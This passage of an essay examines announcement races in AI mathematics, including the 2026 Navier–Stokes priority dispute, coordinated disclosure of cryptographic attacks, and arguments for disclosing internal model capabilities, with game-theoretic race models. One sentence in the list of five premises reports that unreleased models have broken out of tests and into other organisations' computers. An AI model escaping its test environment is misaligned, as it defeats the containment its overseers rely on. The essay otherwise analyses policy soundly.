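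Outsiders could catch these faults only because they had material to examine. If Sakana had published only the 100x figure, main_horse would have had no code to run.

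## The incentive to announce first

A laboratory that fears a rival will publish first may be reluctant to spend even one day checking its result. In September 2026, two mathematicians with a computer-checked result wanted several more weeks to write it up, but the same fear led them to rush out drafts they thought were poor.

### From a private proof to rival announcements

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay institute's prize problem is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Euler equations describe the same motion without viscosity, or internal friction, so mathematicians often work on the two together. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the successful approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa,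 who produce a blow-up by pushing the fluid with an outside force. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but their force was too irregular to meet the prize problem's conditions.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who later released the Riemann proof, spent about a year trying to make the force smooth. They used several AI models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and Buckmaster describes the collaboration as purely personal. On 15 August 2026 they obtained a blow-up for the Euler equations, and on 22 August Lean accepted the proof. The written version was barely readable, according to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, so they began working through it step by step before publishing.

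The news spread in a garbled form. Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI heard from people at OpenAI that Anthropic had solved one of the Clay problems, and then that it had solved two. In posts collected in eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), Glazer reports that the original rumour was that Claude had proved that Navier–Stokes flows never blow up, and had also proved the Hodge conjecture, an unrelated problem in geometry. The pair had solved neither problem, and their Euler result pointed towards blow-up.

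OpenAI heard the rumour on Tuesday 1 September and set a new internal model to work on all the open Clay problems. By OpenAI's account, nearly 100 AI agents took about 50 hours to find a blow-up for the Euler equations with no external force. The company then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished on Saturday 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

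By then Buckmaster had heard the rumour too and had written to OpenAI to say that the pair would publish shortly. On Sunday 6 September he spoke twice by phone with Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team. Bubeck had thought the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes, but learned that they had solved Euler. Buckmaster learned that OpenAI had solved Navier–Stokes, the bigger problem, using a smooth outside force. They could not agree on how to release the results.

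Buckmaster posted three papers with Lean code, and his account of the calls, at 11:58 p.m. Eastern time on Monday 7 September. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result about 12 hours later and published a paper and Lean code the same day. The company recognised the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a smooth force and said it did not intend to claim the Clay prize.

Buckmaster apologised for the papers and wrote that the one on Euler "can only be described as AI slop". The pair also believed they had found a blow-up for an easier version of Navier–Stokes, but they held that paper back because Lean had not finished checking it. The hurry therefore made their work harder to read but no less reliable. Authors without a formal proof would have had to rush the checking as well.

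### What is still unproven

Both sides agree that OpenAI started on the problem because of a rumour about somebody else's work. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that "we were curious if ours could do it too". The two sides disagree about how much the rumour revealed. Buckmaster suspects that it included the pair's method, because he knew of almost nobody else trying to use a smooth force. OpenAI says it gave different groups of agents every version of the problem, with and without a force.

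The choice of method is fairly weak evidence of a leak. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their approach, OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and OpenAI's paper discusses the two men's work. If OpenAI heard the same version of the rumour as Glazer, the rumour would have led it in the wrong direction. Accounts also differ on how similar the proofs are. OpenAI says they differ significantly, whereas Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. After a first look, Alpöge thought it was closer to another Euler proof that he and Buckmaster had.

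The question of private data is more serious. Buckmaster had been putting the pair's drafts into Codex throughout the project. He says he asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on those sessions and got no answer, but that he doesn't know whether it did and is not accusing anyone. OpenAI says no person or agent looked at the pair's work before they published it. It considers it unlikely that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but says it "cannot rule out" the possibility.

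OpenAI had been training the new model since 28 August, and Buckmaster pointed out that this was after the pair had found their result. The training data could therefore have included their drafts, but Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, found no evidence proving that it did. Much depends on the kind of account the pair used. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, and people with personal accounts can opt out, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. TNW notes that details of the accounts and the agents' logs would help to settle the matter.

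Bubeck first told Alpöge in a message that the model had found the proof "with very little human input". This is hard to accept as stated because, by OpenAI's own account, people moved agents between problems, used Codex to pass the best ideas between groups and switched to a newer version of the model along the way. Bubeck replies that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics. Both statements may be true, since a team can manage a search well without supplying the mathematics.

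Buckmaster says Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author. Bubeck says he never asked for this on Buckmaster and Alpöge's own work. He recalls discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, with Buckmaster as lead author, and saying that things would be simpler if Alpöge didn't work for Anthropic. Buckmaster also says he was offered the chance to write up OpenAI's result alone, so the two may be describing the same proposal. They agree that Bubeck asked why Buckmaster would risk his career by going public. Buckmaster took this as a threat, while Bubeck called it an "extremely poor choice of words" and apologised.

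### Waiting as a repeated game

A simple game shows why two laboratories can race to announce a result even if both would prefer to wait. Suppose laboratories A and B have each just solved the same problem. Each can wait until outsiders have checked the work, or announce early. The points below are invented and stand for everything a laboratory gains from the result, including credit and publicity.

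| | B waits | B announces early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A announces early | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B waits, A gets 5 by announcing early and 3 by waiting. If B announces early, A gets 1 by announcing early and 0 by waiting. Announcing early is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both announce early and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had waited. Once Buckmaster and Alpöge expected OpenAI to publish, they were better off releasing a poor draft early than publishing a good paper second.

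Both laboratories can have reason to keep waiting if they face this choice repeatedly. Suppose both wait until one announces early, after which both announce early in every later round. Let δ be the weight a laboratory gives to the next round compared with this one. If δ is 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 of a point now. The weight is lower if the next round is far away or may never happen.

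A laboratory that always waits gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). One that announces early gets 5 now and 1 in each later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Waiting is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. This assumes the harshest punishment the game allows, and a more forgiving rival would raise the threshold.

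A new laboratory may enter after each round, with probability q, and ignore the arrangement. If it does, everyone announces early from then on. Compared with a permanent race at 1 point a round, waiting is worth 2 extra points a round for as long as the arrangement lasts, or 2/(1 − δ(1 − q)) in total. Announcing early is worth 4 extra points once. Waiting is therefore at least as good only if δ ≥ 0.5/(1 − q).

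| Chance per round that a newcomer ends the arrangement | Lowest δ at which waiting survives |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.56 |
| 20% | 0.63 |
| 30% | 0.71 |
| 40% | 0.83 |
| 50% | 1.00 |

Two laboratories with a δ of 0.6 wait if there is no chance of a newcomer, because waiting is worth 7.5 points and announcing early is worth 6.5. A 20% chance of a newcomer lowers the value of waiting to about 6.35 points, so they announce early even if no newcomer has appeared yet.

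Newcomers seem to be common in AI mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that on 31 August a preprint lowered a bound on the gaps between prime numbers from 246 to 240. By 3 and 4 September, AI companies were racing to announce their own improvements on social media. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, a third party, Anima Anandkumar of Caltech, announced a different approach to the Euler equations after seeing Buckmaster's post, and said her group had been working on it for much of the year.

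Many mathematicians never get one result of this size, so their δ in such a race may be close to zero. Alpöge, though, had another within three months. A company with a strong model can expect many more results and should find it easier to wait. But the game assumes that everybody can tell when someone has broken the arrangement. OpenAI could say it had kept to such an arrangement, since Lean had checked its proof and the company had offered to let the pair publish first. The companies at the 2025 olympiad disagreed about how long the organisers had asked them to wait.

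### How races affect the quality of research

*Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models how researchers who fear a rival decide how much longer to work on a result that is already good enough to publish. Each researcher makes a breakthrough in private and claims priority by disclosing it. Waiting improves the work but gives a rival more time to disclose first.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a paper is worth 60 points today and 65 after another week of work, but only 32.5 if a rival publishes during that week. With a 5% chance of a rival publishing, waiting is worth 0.95 × 65 + 0.05 × 32.5, or about 63 points, so the author should wait. With a 20% chance, waiting is worth 58.5, so the author should publish now. The decision changes at a risk of about 15%. Buckmaster and Alpöge's estimate of that risk must have jumped well past any such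 threshold on 6 September.

With two equally able researchers, the model has a single equilibrium, in which neither would want to change strategy alone. If their abilities differ, Bobtcheff and colleagues find that the researcher who makes discoveries faster lets them mature longer, presumably because a slower rival is less of a threat. By this reasoning, OpenAI could have waited longer than the pair, since it had far more computing power.

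The best evidence on the effects of racing comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) extends the model by letting researchers choose which projects to enter. The extended model predicts that researchers will rush important projects most, because those projects attract more rivals. Hill and Stein tested this with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data. These scores measure the quality of a team's work, regardless of the protein's importance.

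They estimated each protein's potential by predicting its later citations from facts known before the work began, such as the protein's type and the number of earlier papers about it. Proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th, an increase of 4 percentage points. Teams finished the high-potential proteins more than two months faster, and the quality of their work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

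Hill and Stein tested whether quality falls with potential because important proteins are harder to measure well, and found that controlling for complexity made little difference. They also looked at structural-genomics groups, which the US government funds to map a wide range of proteins. These groups care less about being first, and only about 20% of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. Quality fell less steeply with potential in these groups, which suggests that difficulty doesn't explain the whole pattern. In a separate survey experiment, scientists randomly assigned to imagine stronger competition said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks.

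Other teams later recovered most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run a new experiment, which typically cost $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since the archive opened in 1971. The closest equivalent in mathematics is rewriting a correct but unreadable proof. The size of the effect may not carry over, however, because protein structures vary in quality, while a proof that Lean has accepted is correct however quickly somebody wrote it.

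The penalty for coming second is smaller than scientists think. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used deposits in the Protein Data Bank to identify 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017. Teams deposit their structures shortly after submitting a paper, and the archive usually keeps the data hidden for two to six months. If two teams both deposited the same structure before either deposit became public, they must have been racing, even if neither knew it. The losing paper got 21% fewer citations than the winner, which gave it 44% of the pair's total.

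The 822 structural biologists surveyed by Hill and Stein, however, expected a penalty of 59%. They also put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3%. Researchers may therefore hurry partly because they overestimate the penalty for coming second. Reputation also matters. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65% of the citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%.

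### Announcements before a share offering

A company can have a reason to hurry even without a scientific rival. On the day in May 2026 when OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture, news outlets reported that the company was preparing to offer shares to the public, according to Ars Technica's *Mathematicians warn of AI threats to profession as industry encroaches* (2026). A striking result may raise the price investors will pay in a share sale, but only if the company announces it before the sale.

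The shared date doesn't show that OpenAI timed the result for investors. OpenAI may not have controlled when reporters published the story about the shares, and nine mathematicians had already checked the proof. The *Leiden Declaration*, with its complaint about "market timelines", came out two weeks later, but a working group had spent eight months on it, so the phrase was probably not a response to the events of that one day.

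OpenAI was still preparing its offering when it announced the Navier–Stokes result. TNW's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* argues that presenting the proof as evidence of how fast the company's models are improving has commercial value. The costs support this argument, because they exceeded the $1 million prize, which OpenAI did not want. Bubeck put the computing bill at several million dollars, and Willison calculates that the output for all the problems OpenAI tried would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The company's stated reason was to inform the world about the pace of progress, which is compatible with also wanting to inform investors.

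Outsiders already expect AI companies to time research announcements around financial events. Andrew Curran, who writes about AI, predicted in a widely read post that Anthropic would announce a Navier–Stokes proof before its IPO. The prediction about the proof was wrong, but few readers would have found the reasoning strange.

In the waiting game, an approaching share sale adds a one-time bonus to announcing early. If the bonus is b points, the threshold for waiting becomes δ ≥ (2 + b)/(4 + b), or about 0.67 for a bonus of 2 points. Nobody has measured what a theorem adds to a company's share price, so the true bonus could be close to zero. It could be negative for a doubtful result, since a company about to sell shares has more to lose if its claim turns out to be wrong.

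### Joint release and deposit with a third party

In a joint release, laboratories with similar results agree to publish together. OpenAI offered Buckmaster and Alpöge a similar arrangement on 6 September. Buckmaster says one proposal was for the pair to post their Euler result and for OpenAI to post its Navier–Stokes result the next day. The releases came out in that order anyway, about 12 hours apart. Willison says OpenAI was willing to wait for Buckmaster to publish, but there is no public account of it offering to wait the weeks the pair wanted.

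A promise doesn't change the points in the game. If the two sides meet only once, each still gets 5 by breaking the agreement and 3 by keeping it, so the penalty for a breach has to be more than 2 points. A contract could set that penalty if the laboratories signed it before either knew who was ahead. They would also need a way to find out that they had solved the same problem, and asking could set off a race, as the rumour did.

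A neutral third party, such as a mathematical society, could solve the second difficulty by holding a sealed copy of each laboratory's result. If two laboratories deposited results on the same problem, the society would tell both and set a release date. The Protein Data Bank shows that an archive can keep dated results secret for months. But structural biologists still race, because credit goes to the team whose structure becomes public first, regardless of which team deposited first.

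Deposits would therefore help only if journals, prize committees and reporters gave credit by date of deposit. Announcing early would then gain a laboratory much less over a rival with an older sealed copy. Laboratories would race to deposit instead, and might submit half-finished work to reserve a famous problem. In mathematics, requiring a complete Lean proof would prevent most of these premature deposits. Buckmaster and Alpöge could have deposited such a proof on 22 August, two weeks before OpenAI had its proof, and then taken their time writing it up. The arrangement would fail if people came to believe that the society leaked.

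### Shared credit for near-simultaneous results

Some journals now consider scooped papers submitted within a grace period. In the game, this would divide the 5 points that went entirely to the early announcer. If credit split as citations do in structural biology, the early announcer would get 2.8 points and the one who waited would get 2.2. Waiting would then be better whatever the rival did, because it would earn 3 points instead of 2.8 if the rival also waited, and 2.2 instead of 1 if the rival announced early.

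If laboratories expect the same larger penalty as the surveyed biologists, they will think the split is about 3.55 to 1.45. Announcing early then looks better than the 3 points from waiting, provided the rival waits. Sharing credit works only if researchers know about it, so a journal or prize committee would have to announce its rule well in advance. The rule would also have little effect on journalists and investors, who have no reason to divide their attention 56 to 44.

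A grace period of a few weeks for shared credit is reasonable if a second team can't start from nothing and finish within it, but OpenAI's agents needed only 88 hours. With systems this fast, a laboratory could see a rival's announcement, spend a few million dollars on the same problem and claim half the credit for a "simultaneous" discovery. To share the credit, a laboratory should have to prove that it already had the result when its rival announced.

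### Hash commitments

A hash commitment provides such proof without revealing the result. A hash function turns any file into a short code, which is always 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256. The SHA-256 code for "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3, and adding a full stop to the sentence changes the beginning to ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to an unknown file, or to find two files with the same code.

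A laboratory with a finished proof would use it like this:

1. It puts the paper and the Lean code into one file and stops editing it.
2. It adds a long random string. Without this, a rival could guess a short text, such as "Navier–Stokes flows can blow up", compute its code and compare.
3. It computes the code for the whole file and keeps an exact copy, because changing even one comma later would produce a different code.
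4. It publishes the code somewhere that fixes the date and that it can't alter afterwards, such as a printed newspaper. It doesn't need to name the problem, which could start a race.
5. When it is ready, it releases the file with the random string. Anyone can compute the code again and check that it matches.

A match proves that the file existed when the code was published, but not that the theorem is true or who did the work. Readers can check the theorem once they have the Lean source, but someone who had stolen the file could have published the same code.

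A laboratory could also reveal its files selectively. It could write one short file claiming a conjecture is true and another claiming it is false, publish both codes, and later reveal only the file that turned out to be right. With 100 codes, it could appear to have predicted almost anything. Accepting only complete proofs would prevent this. For other kinds of result, a laboratory could number its codes and eventually reveal the file behind each one.

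A laboratory can publish a hash of its results file to show later that it had the result before announcing it. This makes waiting safer only if others assign credit by the date of the hash, and nothing forces the laboratory ever to release the file. Until then, a hospital or government that needs the result can learn nothing about it from the hash.

If Buckmaster and Alpöge had published a code on 22 August, they could have shown that they had their Euler proof ten days before OpenAI's agents started. OpenAI conceded their priority on that result anyway. The code might have made the pair less anxious to publish that night, but it would not have stopped OpenAI from solving the bigger problem first. It also could not have shown whether the pair's Codex sessions had helped train the model that solved it.

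## Who should be told first, and when delay does harm

A hash commitment lets a laboratory keep a result secret without losing its claim to be first, but secrecy can leave other people in danger. If a model finds a flaw in a bank's software, the bank needs to know before thieves do. Its customers may need to know too, even if the bank objects. Security researchers deal with this through coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the people who can repair a flaw before they tell anyone else.

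### Ninety days, with or without a repair

The best-known deadline belongs to Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in other companies' software as well as Google's own. Its procedure is roughly this:

1. A researcher reports the flaw privately to the software's maker, which starts a 90-day clock.
2. If the maker releases a repair in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install it.
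3. If there is no repair after 90 days, Project Zero publishes anyway. A maker that has nearly finished can get 14 more days.
4. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets seven days instead of 90.

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes on reports from many researchers, normally allows 45 days.

Publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, and in a particular case it may do more harm than waiting. The justification is that enforcing a deadline in one case pushes makers to repair flaws sooner in all the others. Repairs cost money, and a maker that can keep a flaw quiet indefinitely may put off the repair for years, leaving the flaw open to anyone else who finds it. A maker that expects publication on day 91 has a strong reason to finish by day 90. This works only if makers believe the deadline, so a researcher can't grant every request for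 more time. By Project Zero's count in 2019, about 96% of the flaws it reported had been repaired within its deadline.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it also announces, about a week after each report, which product has a flaw and when the 90 days end. It leaves out the details that would help an attacker. Users learn early that a problem exists, and the maker can't deny it.

Attacks on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, fit this routine badly. No single company can repair a standard that thousands of products use, and replacing it takes years. A replacement also can't protect messages already recorded. Some encrypted data collected today could still do damage if decrypted a decade from now, as Martin (2026) notes in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

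### HAWK, a candidate that nobody used yet

HAWK was a proposed method for digital signatures, which show who sent a file and that nobody has altered it. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers. In May 2026 it was one of nine candidates that the US standards institute, NIST, advanced to the third round of a selection process, according to The Hacker News (2026). On 28 July, Anthropic published an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. An Anthropic researcher had developed the attack with Claude Mythos Preview.

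Anthropic gave the attack to HAWK's authors in June. It also sent advance copies to US government and industry partners and asked academics to confirm the result. The public release and a message to NIST's mailing list went out together, and the authors withdrew HAWK 17 hours later. As qtonicquantum points out in *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*, that figure is easy to misread because the authors had already had weeks to check the mathematics.

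The wait of four to eight weeks gave the people best able to find a mistake in the attack time to look for one. It protected no users, because no product relied on HAWK. Other researchers may have spent those weeks studying HAWK without knowing about the attack, but that small harm seems worth accepting for an announcement that nobody had to correct.

### The lattice papers of 30 November

Anthropic's next cryptography announcement concerned standards already in use. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are NIST's main replacements for today's encryption and signatures, meant to resist quantum computers. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 16 November, Anthropic gave several cryptographers results about lattices. Two weeks later it published four papers, and the cryptographers, as the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published their own view the same day.

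One of the papers describes a new quantum computer attack. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that breaking the two standards with this attack would take vastly more computation than with the best known attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. Even 2^1000 operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards.

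The attack matters because it means that enlarging each component of the standards would increase security against quantum computers much more slowly than experts had believed. In practice, designers strengthen the standards by adding components of the same size, so this weakness doesn't apply directly. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, but doesn't yet know whether the improvements will make any real system easier to break.

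CIRG's main advice was to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than this attack needs. A company that heard only "AI finds attack on post-quantum encryption" might have postponed the move. The two weeks of private review were useful because they allowed the right advice to come out with the news.

But the review didn't stay private. Martin reports two weeks of rumours, including false claims that RSA, a widely used older system, had been broken. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, describes how CIRG's website made things worse by listing eminent cryptographers and promising a statement, which people took as a sign of catastrophe. Knodel concludes that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, which is good advice for commentators. But Anthropic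 and CIRG might have done better to copy Project Zero and announce, once the reviewers were confident, that a result was coming on 30 November and that it broke no system in use.

NIST responded on 3 December that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards (NIST, 2026). It also told organisations to speed up their move to those standards.

CIRG also asked AI laboratories to report which systems they had attacked without success and how much effort they had spent. These failures belong in the attempt count, but they are also useful in themselves. If a strong model attacks a scheme for a month without success, that is some evidence that the scheme is safe, and defenders don't get that evidence from a laboratory that publishes only its successes.

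### The discoveries that remain secret

A separate set of findings is still unpublished. On 2 December, three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". One of the three was the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects government secrets. In a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). The two statements may be compatible, because the NSA's notice was for owners of systems that hold classified information, who have to keep some secrets for decades.

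Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the next day that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice papers. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, would not name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. The centre had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

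On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the findings were theirs (Anthropic, 2026). They wrote that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They also said that the post-quantum standards were unaffected, and that they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

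The government had also asked the laboratories to pause this kind of research, not just to keep quiet about it. Private talks had been going on since the summer, and officials wanted the pause partly because they feared that China might steal the research, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused, according to the anonymous sources in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story. The same sources say the NSA is considering a rule that would give it the first look at any significant finding.

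The NSA is an awkward choice for that role. Coordinated disclosure normally begins with the people who will repair the flaw. The NSA can warn the owners of government systems, but it also breaks codes, so an unrepaired weakness is useful to it. There is no public evidence that it has exploited these weaknesses. NIST, which sets civilian standards, has no such conflict. However, its statement of 3 December didn't clearly address the secret findings.

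Official silence has caused problems. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) writes that the experts who know the details have promised secrecy, so everyone else has to guess. The head of Cloudflare, a large internet company, advised people to assume that both main families of current encryption were affected, while Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said people were reading too much into the warnings. Soghoian worries most that frightened organisations will rush to replace their encryption and knock important systems offline.

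Naming the affected algorithm would help defenders even if the attack method were withheld, because someone with ten systems to replace would know which to replace first. But attackers would also learn where to look, and that hint may greatly help someone who can search with thousands of AI agents. Withholding the name for a while is therefore defensible.

The lack of a public date for releasing the discovery is harder to defend. One of the Reuters sources says some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027, and Britain's timetable gives even the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. If a rival can repeat the discovery within a few months, secrecy will end long before most users are safe. Outsiders can't estimate when a rival might repeat it, because the companies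 won't say when they made the discovery.

### The case for disclosing internal capabilities

The companies found these weaknesses with models that nobody outside the companies could use. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, had proposed a rule for such cases in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (*Time*, 2024). Under their rule, a laboratory should tell the public when it first sees that a model has a major new capability, as measured by the laboratory's own safety plan, even if it has no product to launch. The argument for such a rule depends on five premises.

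1. **Laboratories have systems well ahead of the public ones.** This is clearly true at times. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* describes how Anthropic announced that model on 7 April 2026 while giving access only to a closed network of partners.
2. **An unreleased system can affect outsiders.** Its developer can use it for research, and thieves can steal it. Unreleased models have also broken out of tests and into other organisations' computers.
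3. **Outsiders can't find out for themselves.** They do hear rumours, but the ones about lattices in November were wrong on the point that mattered most to the public.
4. **Outsiders can do something useful with the news.** This varies a great deal. A bank can replace its encryption sooner and a legislature can hold hearings, but most people can't do much about a model that is good at biology.
5. **A laboratory can describe what a system does without revealing how to copy it.** Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. It is harder in cryptography, where naming the system that a model has weakened gives away part of the discovery.

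The first three premises are strong enough to show that someone outside the laboratory should be told. Whether the public should be told at once depends on the last two. Those hold for a model that can find flaws in ordinary software, because every software maker can start looking for flaws in its own products, but they are doubtful for a model that can design a pathogen. In that case, the laboratory should probably tell officials and vaccine makers first.

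Current law mostly requires developers to inform officials before the public. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public gets a report only when the developer deploys a model. The European Union's AI Act gives developers two weeks to notify the European Commission once a general-purpose model meets the test for "systemic risk", which is based mainly on the computing power used in training. Officials therefore learn that a large model exists but little about what it can do.

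A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could get access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is enough time to run tests and warn a few operators of critical systems. But because access is tied to a release date, the order does little about a model that a laboratory uses privately for a year. The order also disclaims any licensing requirement, although Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models and that the NSA examines unreleased ones more thoroughly than the public knows. Early access lets the government prepare, but it doesn't satisfy Kokotajlo and Ball's proposal, because the public can't tell what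 the government learned or did in response.

### Whether news of a capability speeds up rivals

The main argument against prompt disclosure is that it makes rivals hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives a mathematical version. Several teams race to build a powerful AI system. Each team is randomly assigned a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system works. If the system fails, it causes a disaster for everyone.

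A team gets 1 point if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e measures hostility. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know that one leads by a gap of Δ, and the leader chooses safety s. If the second team accepts defeat, it can expect s(1 − e) points. To overtake, it has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then roughly what it can expect to get. It accepts defeat if

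s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a gap of 0.1 leads to a safety level of 0.1 and a 90% chance of disaster, while a gap of 0.9 lowers that chance to 10%.

If neither team knows even its own capability, neither can tell whether the race is close. Solving the model for two teams with e = 1 gives these chances of disaster:

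| What the teams know | Capabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Capabilities spread evenly from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns. The second column is safer overall because capabilities differ more there, so cutting safety is less likely to decide the race.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions that the highest score always wins, however small the lead, and that there is only one prize. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager relaxed the first assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), where a better performance makes victory more likely but not certain. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead counts for more. They also found that rivals who learn they are close cut corners,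 while rivals who learn they are far apart can be careful, so disclosing capabilities may raise or lower the risk.

The older model shows both effects. In the first column, knowing both capabilities is more dangerous than ignorance when the gap is below 0.5 and safer when it is above. The gap between two random teams is below 0.5 three-quarters of the time, so disclosure does harm on average.

Both models may fit AI laboratories poorly. Laboratories publish scores every few months and hire each other's staff, so they already know roughly who is ahead. Hiding one capability won't return them to the situation in the top row of the table. The models also treat capability as fixed, so the only thing a laboratory in them can learn from the news is who is ahead.

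Rivals can also learn that something is possible, as OpenAI did from the rumour that started its work on Navier–Stokes. This seems to me the stronger form of the argument, and it doesn't depend on a race model.

A head start matters little if the result is a theorem, but if it is a new way to break encryption, the head start could go to a hostile government. That is a good reason to keep some capabilities from the public for a time, but a poor reason to keep them from the people who have to build the defences.

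### Google DeepMind's "strategic" papers

A company can also delay research because competitors might use it. The *Financial Times* article *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former researchers, who described a stricter review in which authors had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One doubted that the company would now release a paper like the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

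Although it was called an embargo, this was a publication delay, which can be legitimate. Google pays for the research, and no company has a duty to give its rivals a better training method. Most of these papers probably contained nothing that anyone outside the industry urgently needed.

Some of the reported cases are harder to defend. According to the *Financial Times*, researchers at the company said it was reluctant to publish results that made its Gemini models look bad next to competitors. They also said it had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because the paper might look like an attack on a rival. A person close to the company denied that it blocks security papers, and said it gives other developers time to fix problems before publication. If the researchers' account is right, customers went without safety information, and nobody used the delay to make them safer.

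### A test for protective delay

Motives are hard to prove, and a delay can protect the public and help the company at once. It is easier to ask what happens during the wait. Four questions separate most cases:

1. Who will be safer because of the wait, and what are they doing with the time?
2. What will end it, and can anyone outside the laboratory tell when that has happened?
3. Is the laboratory holding back only the part that could do harm?
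4. Would it wait as long if the result made the company look better, or worse?

| Delay | Who uses the time | What ends it | What stays secret meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK, four to eight weeks | Its authors, to check the attack | A release coordinated with the authors | The whole result |
| Lattice papers, two weeks | Cryptographers, to assess the danger | Publication beside their assessment | The whole result |
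| Withheld weaknesses | Governments and companies, to replace their encryption | No public date or condition | Methods, algorithms and dates of discovery |
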